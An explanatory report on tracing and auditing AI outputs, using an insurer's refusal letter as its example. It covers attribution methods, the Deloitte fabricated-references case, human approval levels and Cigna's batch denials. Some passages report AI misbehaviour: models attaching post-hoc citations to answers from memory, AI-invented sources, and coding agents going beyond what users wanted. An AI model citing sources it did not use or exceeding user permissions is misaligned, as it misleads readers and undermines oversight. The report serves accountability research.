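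Investigators can remove documents in groups instead. The most thorough version uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. In the knee example, with the policy wording always present, the notes would score 2.33 and the surgeon's letter 2.28, which add up to the full 4.6. The number of combinations doubles with each document, so 20 documents have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by scoring how well each source supports each key point of an answer, and gives more of the credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. Dividing credit by a formula is a sensible way to pay publishers, for example,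 but it doesn't show the claimant whether the model drew on the notes or the surgeon's letter.

Computing time is a smaller problem. The basic test needs one run of the model for each document plus one with everything included. Liu and colleagues made it more than 300 times faster, partly by running most of the test on a smaller model from the same family, which gives similar scores.

### Changing a document instead of removing it

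When several documents contain the same fact, an investigator can change it in all of them and run the request again. If every mention of 2019 is changed to 2022 and the new letter gives 2022, the model took the date from the documents. If the new letter still gives 2019, the date came from somewhere else, such as the handler's request or the model's training. This test doesn't show whether the model used the notes or the surgeon's letter. Putting a different false date in each might show which it used, but a model that notices the conflict may behave differently from how it did in March.

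In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this method to six small open models, mostly on questions answerable from Wikipedia. They replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and measured how often the models still answered with the original value. Among cases with a clear result, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, so the model family matters as well as size. Much larger models might do worse if the trend continues, but nobody has tested that with this method.

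The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these answers from memory, about as often as to answers they took from the passages. A reader therefore can't identify the answers from memory by looking for missing citations.

The rates depend on how the researchers changed the fact. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, presumably because the model relied less on the less plausible dates. Abbas and colleagues also found that their first version had accidentally roughly doubled the rates because it changed the text of a passage but not its title. A model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". An insurer running this test on its own files would have to find and change every copy of the fact, including those in file names.

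A model can't have learned about this claimant's knee in training, so the risk is that it guessed or took a detail from the handler's request. General statements are more likely to come from training. For example, the letter might say that a torn meniscus usually develops over years and cite the medical notes, when the model would have written the same sentence without them. Abbas and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The 7-billion-parameter model ignored the changed passage in 13.2% of cases when it could already produce the fact without documents, and in 2.9% when it could not.

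### Whether a citation names the source the model used

Readers usually check a citation by looking up the source and seeing whether it supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if it does, and faithful only if the model also relied on that source. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and then looks for a retrieved document that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

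To test whether a model cites documents for what they establish, researchers copied a few words of its answer into another document and asked the question again. A model that cites this way should ignore the addition. When the altered document was one that the system had judged relevant but the first answer had not cited, Command R+, a large model built for this kind of work, cited it in 57% of cases. It cited randomly chosen documents, altered the same way, in 12% of cases.

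Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with stricter controls. In one case, their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 3% of cases on a set based on web pages. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the copied words reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models trained further to search and answer correctly, and found that their citations were no better.

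The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't show whether the model answered from memory or took the fact from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. In either case, the insurer's citation would send the claimant to the wrong document.

Software that judges whether a passage supports a statement doesn't reliably show whether the model used that passage. When Abbas and colleagues tested such software, it did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The argument is good for ordinary documents, but the passages in the experiment had been edited to contradict the remembered answers, so the software was also missing plain contradictions. Their best alternative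 compares the model's probabilities with and without the documents, but more than half of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

### A record that links the letter to its sources

Because tests after the fact are this uncertain, some designs focus on recording the links as they arise. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that records six types of event: source, retrieval, data transformation, inference (the model producing an output), decision, and attestation (a person signing off an earlier event). Each event lists the person, model or program responsible and links to the earlier events it depends on.

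For the insurer's letter, the record would link the handler's approval to the decision to refuse, then to the model's draft, the retrieval, and the policy wording and medical notes. An auditor in November could follow these links back from the refusal. The record can store a hash of the notes instead of the notes themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. The insurer can then prove which version the assistant retrieved, provided it has kept that version elsewhere.

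Each event also includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an event later breaks the chain. Nakrani tested this by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. Recording took about 22 millionths of a second per event, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani notes that someone who controls the storage could still hide a change by recalculating the whole chain, unless the insurer has given the latest hash to an outsider.

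The evaluation covers speed and tampering, but not whether the links are true, which the design assumes. A link from the draft to the medical notes records that the notes were in the model's input, so it is good evidence that they were retrieved, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on them.

### The Deloitte report and its missing sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist.

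An outsider found the faulty references by looking them up. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. A journalist wrote to DEWR on 22 August, according to emails the department later released under freedom of information law. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that appeared not to exist, and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney.

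DEWR's staff had already gone through the footnotes once. A second release by DEWR includes an email of 1 July that lists broken links as "formatting issues", with no mention of whether the works existed. After the journalist's enquiry, staff checked each reference and marked it as accurate or in need of review, with notes such as "This report does not exist". They also noted that several of the cited web pages had changed since the report came out.

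Deloitte's first explanation did not mention AI. In a proposed press statement on 22 August, it wrote that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter to DEWR the same day, it said that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and supplied corrections. Five days later the journalist raised an error in the main text. The report attributed an invented quotation to a judge in *Amato*, a case about automated welfare debts, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

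Deloitte revealed the role of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. DEWR had agreed to one use of AI, the analysis of computer code. According to the letter as released by the Department of Finance, the tools for this were based on ChatGPT and licensed by DEWR. According to DEWR's reply to Deloitte on 8 September, Deloitte had now disclosed that it also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte accepted that these two uses had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR objected that Deloitte had never told it this, noted Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

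Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September and maintained that its findings were unaffected. Its covering letter says the methodology now records the agreed use of AI on the technical work, but doesn't mention the other two uses. Fortune reports that the new version appeared quietly on a Friday and Deloitte would pay a partial refund.

The problem continued after that case. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) described fake studies attributed to real researchers in a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that Western Australia wanted its money back for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums.

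Anyone with a library catalogue can check that a source doesn't exist, but it is much harder to establish what the authors used instead. Deloitte's first explanation implies that they had real sources and only the titles were wrong. This is believable for Carney's article, where the journal, year and issue were right, but harder to believe for one of Crawford's supposed books. Six footnotes had cited various pages of it, and Deloitte replaced all six with the same three-author chapter, without page numbers. The chapter may well support the text, but that doesn't show that anyone relied on it in July. Drafts from before the AI completed the citations would be better evidence, because they would show which sources the authors had already attached to each sentence.

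## Whether an output can be traced to training data

A retrieval log covers only the documents that the assistant fetched in March. The model had already learned from a vast amount of other text, which shaped everything in the letter, from its grammar to its use of insurers' conventions for refusing claims. The provider can tell an auditor what data it used to train the model, if it kept the files, but nobody has a file that shows which of that data affected this letter.

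### Why there is no record of influence

Training software repeatedly gives the model a batch of texts, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. A provider can log which texts were in which batch, but the log only records when the model was trained on a document. Every later batch changes the same weights, so the contribution of one document doesn't stay in any one place. Saving every adjustment would hardly help, and for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one adjustment could take up 140 gigabytes.

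Researchers define a document's influence on an output as how the output would differ if the provider had left that document out of training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing part of the data mix are different changes, and that an estimate of one change's effect doesn't carry over to the others. They also distinguish data that shaped an output from sources that merely support what it says.

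Retraining the model without the document can help test whether the document affected the letter, but it is extremely expensive for a large model, and the result is hard to interpret. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025, *MAGIC*). A retrained model might therefore write a different letter for reasons unrelated to the missing document. Researchers can average over many retrained models, which shows how models of this kind depend on the document. Or they can fix all the random choices and study one specific model, which is closer to what the claimant wants to know.

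### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and z′ is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.

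- ∇L(z), the training-loss gradient, has one number per weight. It shows how the loss on the training example would change if that weight rose slightly, and so which way the example pulled the model.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the loss is nearly flat, the other data offer little resistance and one example can move the weights a long way. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the example's pull into an estimated shift in the weights.
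- ∇L(z′), the test-loss gradient, turns that shift into a change in the loss on the output.

A positive score means that removing the example should make the output less likely. The predicted change in loss is the score divided by the number of training examples.

For example, a model with a single weight might predict the cost of any claim as the average of 100 past claims. That average is £20,000, and one of the past claims cost £120,000. A new claim then costs £25,000. If the loss is half the squared error, in thousands of pounds, the gradient is 20 − 120 = −100 for the expensive claim and 20 − 25 = −5 for the new one, and H is 1. The score is therefore 500, and dividing it by the 100 past claims gives an estimate that removing the expensive claim should raise the loss by 5. Removing it actually lowers the average to about £18,990 and raises the loss by 5.56, so the estimate is fairly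 close.

The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which Sindlinger and colleagues note is usually false for neural networks. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is too large to calculate in full, and methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. All of them need the model's weights and the training examples, and a customer who uses a closed model over the internet has neither.

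With that access, scoring is now practical even for large models. Li, Le and colleagues (*LoRIF*, 2026) built an index of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Depending on the settings, the index took up 334 to 1,335 gibibytes, and scoring 1,000 outputs took 4 to 14 minutes. But they tested the scores against the measured effects of removing individual examples only on GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights. The correlation there was about 0.40. The Apertus-70B result therefore shows that scores can be calculated for a model of that size, but it provides much less evidence about whether they are right.

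### Retraining without the flagged data

Ilyas and Engstrom have made the most accurate predictions so far of how removing training data affects a model. Their method calculates the influence of training data exactly, by working backwards through the whole training run. To test it, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, then repeated the fine-tuning with random 1% subsets of the data removed. Predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

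Each output needs its own backward pass, which takes an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) used 50 passes to cover 500 outputs of a 92-million-weight model, and the correlation fell from over 0.99 to 0.39. This limitation matters less for an audit of one disputed letter, which needs only one pass. A bigger obstacle is that the auditor must be able to replay the training exactly, with the same data in the same order and the same starting weights and settings. Many standard training procedures must also be modified before the method works on them.

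Removing flagged examples has changed the behaviour of somewhat larger models. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion weights on datasets in which half the examples were bad (for instance, harmful medical advice). Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the models' malicious or sycophantic behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar test with planted errors, such as Canada in place of Italy. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each planted error and retraining made the false answers less common.

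Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found the opposite for a more ordinary behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions. In four models with one to seven billion weights, they deleted or double-weighted the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples selected by influence scores. The effects were unstable and sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour strongly, so the examples mattered, but their scores had not predicted the effect of deleting them. Planted bad data may be easier to trace than the scattered examples behind an ordinary behaviour.

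All these tests concern fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or point of grammar, and checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples were the right kind, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of its two elements, such as Paris without France.

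Tracing an output can be harder when many training documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-weight model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. A widely used method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each appeared in 50. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

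Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the choice of loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative loss based on the odds. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the alternative, even if it is the word that states the fact. In a separate benchmark, they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 8% when TRAK used the standard loss and by 40% when it used the alternative.

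None of this work tests the pretraining of a model as large as those behind commercial assistants. An auditor can't easily use an open model as a stand-in, because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differ from model to model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. The parties to a dispute would do better to agree on a method before seeing the scores.

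### Searching the training data for matching text

Text matching searches the training data for phrases without estimating their influence on the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the complete training data of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest version's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system's index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

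For each position in an output, the software finds the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, at most about one for every 20 tokens of output, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the output. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

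Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The model may have learned the phrase from other documents, or assembled it from common parts. In the insurer's case, the policy wording may be on a public website and therefore in the training data. If the assistant retrieved the wording and quoted a clause, a search would then find the clause in the training data even though the model copied it from the prompt.

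Finding no match doesn't rule out a source in the training data either, because the search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse at finding the source than a rival method. OLMoTrace also requires the full training data, so only the provider of a closed model could run such a search.

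### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine whether a document was in a model's training data from how the model responds to it. A model tends to assign a slightly higher probability to text it was trained on. But it also assigns a high probability to any predictable text, so stronger methods train many reference models, some with the document and some without, and check which group the model being tested resembles.

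In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied one of the strongest membership inference attacks to models with 10 million to one billion weights. In practical settings, its AUC was below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random document from the training data as more likely to be in that data than a random document from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

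This is weak evidence about a single document. Suppose a test flags 60% of documents that were in the training data and 30% of those that weren't (invented figures, roughly consistent with such a score). If an investigator first thought a document had an even chance of being in the data, a flag would raise that chance to only two in three. Even proof that the document was in the data would not show that it had any effect on the letter.

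### What the insurer can find out

In practice, the insurer will mostly have to rely on what the provider discloses. Some providers publish dataset documentation, such as a datasheet, which describes why a dataset was made, what it contains, and how it was collected and cleaned. A datasheet can show, for example, that a dataset contains few claims from older people, but not what the model learned from it.

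The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* says providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The official template covers the types and size of the data, its sources, any synthetic data, and steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

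*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five public summaries of training data by 12 January 2026. AI Accountability Lab counted 39 by August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and thought about 20 more models should have had one. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, without giving the version. None listed the websites they had crawled, although the template asks for this. The Lab graded most of the summaries C-minus to D for usefulness. Those grades are its own judgement, but an insurer couldn't use such a summary to look up a document.

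California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics. These include the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to *When Courts Become the Regulator* by the law firm Jones Walker. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency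 (AB 2013)*, expected a ruling later in 2026. The case concerns summaries, so even a win for California would not give the insurer access to the data.

A contract could require the provider to state whether it trains on the insurer's data, keep records of any fine-tuning it does for the insurer, and search its training data for a disputed passage on request. The provider may well refuse the search, and a small insurer has little power to insist. An indemnity against copyright claims is probably easier to get, but it only determines who pays for a copied passage and doesn't identify the source.

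### When training data matters to the refusal letter

An auditor can mostly answer the claimant's three questions without tracing the letter to training data. The facts about the claim should come from the medical notes and the grounds for refusal from the policy wording, and the auditor can check the letter against both. The questions about the approval and the two rules concern what staff did. If the letter contains a statement about the claimant that appears nowhere in the model's input, the insurer should correct it whatever its origin.

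Training data matters more if the letter reproduces somebody else's text, such as a paragraph about a stranger's surgery that was in none of the documents the model received. The insurer would then want the provider to search the training data for that paragraph, because the model may have memorised it and could repeat it to other customers. An exact match with a long and unusual passage would be strong evidence of memorisation, but if there were several copies, the search would not reveal which one the model learned from.

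Re-running a claim with one detail changed can show that the model is biased against some claimants, without anyone having to identify a training document. The training data becomes relevant afterwards, when someone has to correct the model or work out whether the provider should have noticed the problem.

The insurer has the best chance of tracing an output to fine-tuning data, because it may hold that data itself. Suppose it fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of its old letters, and the refusal cites an exclusion that the insurer withdrew in January and that appears nowhere in the model's input. A keyword search would quickly find the old letters that mention the exclusion. The insurer could then repeat the fine-tuning without those letters, several times to allow for chance, and see whether the new models still cite the exclusion. It would need the original letters, the training settings and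 access to the same base model, so it has to arrange to keep all three before anyone complains.

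## How much human approval an output received

The insurer can truthfully tell the claimant that a person approved the refusal letter, or that there was "a human in the loop", but neither statement shows how closely the handler looked at it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. By these definitions, a handler who spent an hour with the medical notes and one who approved the letter while talking on the phone would both be in the loop.

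### Six levels of involvement

An auditor needs finer distinctions than this. Each level in the scale below leaves a different record.

| Level | What the person did | Record | What the record does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Able to intervene | Could have stopped or changed the output | Access rights and staff rota for that day | Whether anyone was watching |
| 2. Notified | Received a message about the output | Time of delivery | Whether the person read the message, or read it in time to act |
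| 3. Approved a batch | Accepted many outputs with one act | One approval entry, with a list of the items or the rule that selected them | Whether the person looked at this item |
| 4. Approved this item | Accepted this output on its own | Approval entry with name, time and exact version | Whether the person read it |
| 5. Examined the evidence | Looked at the source documents as well as the output | Log of the documents opened, when and for how long | Whether the person understood them or gave them any weight |
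| 6. Decided independently | Reached a decision before seeing the AI's | The person's own decision, saved before the software displayed the AI's | Whether that decision was careful or correct |

At the first two levels nobody has approved anything. If a manager received an alert about the letter and did nothing, the insurer can't count the silence as approval. Even a click may be only a confirmation, not an authorisation, if the insurer's rules give somebody else the power to refuse claims.

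Level 6 is rare because it gives up much of the time the AI saves. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review system at this level. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, and the software then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences. In the insurer's case, the handler would have to record "pay" or "refuse" before the draft letter appeared.

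The scale measures how closely a person dealt with one output, not how well they reviewed it. A manager who carefully checks a sample from a batch may catch more mistakes than a tired handler who approves the same letters one at a time. No level shows what the approver understood, which Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists among the things that can't be determined even when every required record is present.

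### How people respond to permission prompts

The largest recent set of figures on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate could be appropriate, but checking whether users reject the dangerous ones requires knowing which ones are dangerous.

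Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

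Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that judges whether a command is safe to run. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to announce that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their own work may be more careful. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier then in use wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent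 had gone further than the user wanted. In that post, Anthropic warns against using the classifier in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

Even with these reservations, 13.6% is not a good result. The decline over a session fits what engineers call approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them. Some users skip the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents damaging or mishandling files, and counts 80 that involved automatic approval and 31 in which prompts didn't tell users what they were approving. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file.

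An auditor who finds a long series of approvals should check the settings first. If the user clicked "don't ask again", the entries after that belong at level 1, whatever their label in the log.

### What one approval proves

An approval is evidence that an output is sound only to the extent that people approve sound outputs more often than unsound ones. Dividing one rate by the other gives the factor by which an approval should raise the odds:

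P(approval | safe) ÷ P(approval | dangerous) = 0.97 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.12

This calculation is only an illustration because it combines figures from two settings. The 97% comes from everyday use, where a few of the approved commands were presumably unsafe, and the 86.4% comes from the experiment with paid testers.

Suppose that 95% of the assistant's draft refusals are sound, and that handlers reject sound and unsound drafts at the same rates as people reject ordinary and dangerous commands, which are 3% and 13.6%. The claimant would then learn almost nothing from an approval, which would raise the chance that the draft was sound from 95% to about 95.5%. A rejection would lower it to about 81%.

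Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both rates in one setting. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step. The handler was in a similar position in March, because a refusal can look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the medical notes.

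Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The factor in the table is the safe rate divided by the unsafe rate.

| What the reviewer saw | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Factor | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 16 s |
| Description and exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 | 23 s |
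| Details, original instructions and a full log in time order | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 33 s |

Showing people more of the evidence made their approvals more reliable. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each screen failed in 7 of 30 cases when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

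If two approvers judge independently, their factors multiply, so two approvals of the weakest kind (1.12 each) give a combined factor of only about 1.25. A second approver who can see the first approval isn't judging independently, so the combined factor is then probably lower.

### Automation bias

Even a rested and attentive reviewer may show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The insurer's handler faces the same imbalance of effort if approving a refusal takes one click and overturning it means writing a new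 letter.

Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by asking people to judge a case unaided, showing them the AI's answer, and counting how often a wrong answer makes them abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes this measure and notes that evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

The size of automation bias varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point with the general public and found automation bias rates below 10% in both samples. Among the experiments that the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Many of the positive results came from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.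 The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks close to their real work.

That is encouraging for the insurer, since claims handlers are experts of a kind, but expertise doesn't fully protect people from an AI's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It also describes a study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back to their old habits. So a test of handlers in the first month after the assistant arrives may be a poor predictor of how they treat its drafts a year later, when they could be relying on them more or less.

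### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The dispute over the US health insurer Cigna is about how much review a doctor's signature implies. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. According to former employees, doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

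Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the resulting letters, signed by a Cigna medical director. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. According to internal records, the director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. An outside reviewer later found the test was justified, and Cigna paid. If ProPublica's account is right, van Terheyden's claim got a level 3 approval, but the signed letter looked like the result of an individual review.

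Cigna (2023) called the portrayal inaccurate, saying that PxDx is simple code-matching software with no AI or algorithm, and that it does not deny patients care because the check happens after treatment. In a fuller statement, Cigna said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and medical directors review those where the codes don't match. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's, since 300,000 denials could be 6% of five million claims. The two accounts conflict over what the medical directors did with the mismatches.

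Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, by using the software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). It held that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide merely because "a medical director pushes the button" afterwards. The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

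A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the patients. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims.

The case is still far from trial. *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the two remaining patients to ask to represent others in a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

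### When a decision is "solely automated"

In Europe the degree of human involvement can determine which legal rights a person has. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal to pay £12,000 under an insurance contract very probably qualifies as significant. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and demand human intervention. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, such as medical notes.

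An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human approval. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require the human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage, as part of assessing a system's risks. A decision would still count as automated if the handler could not overturn the assistant, or routinely applied its drafts without influencing the result.

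The EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe applicants no explanation and the bank usually couldn't give one.

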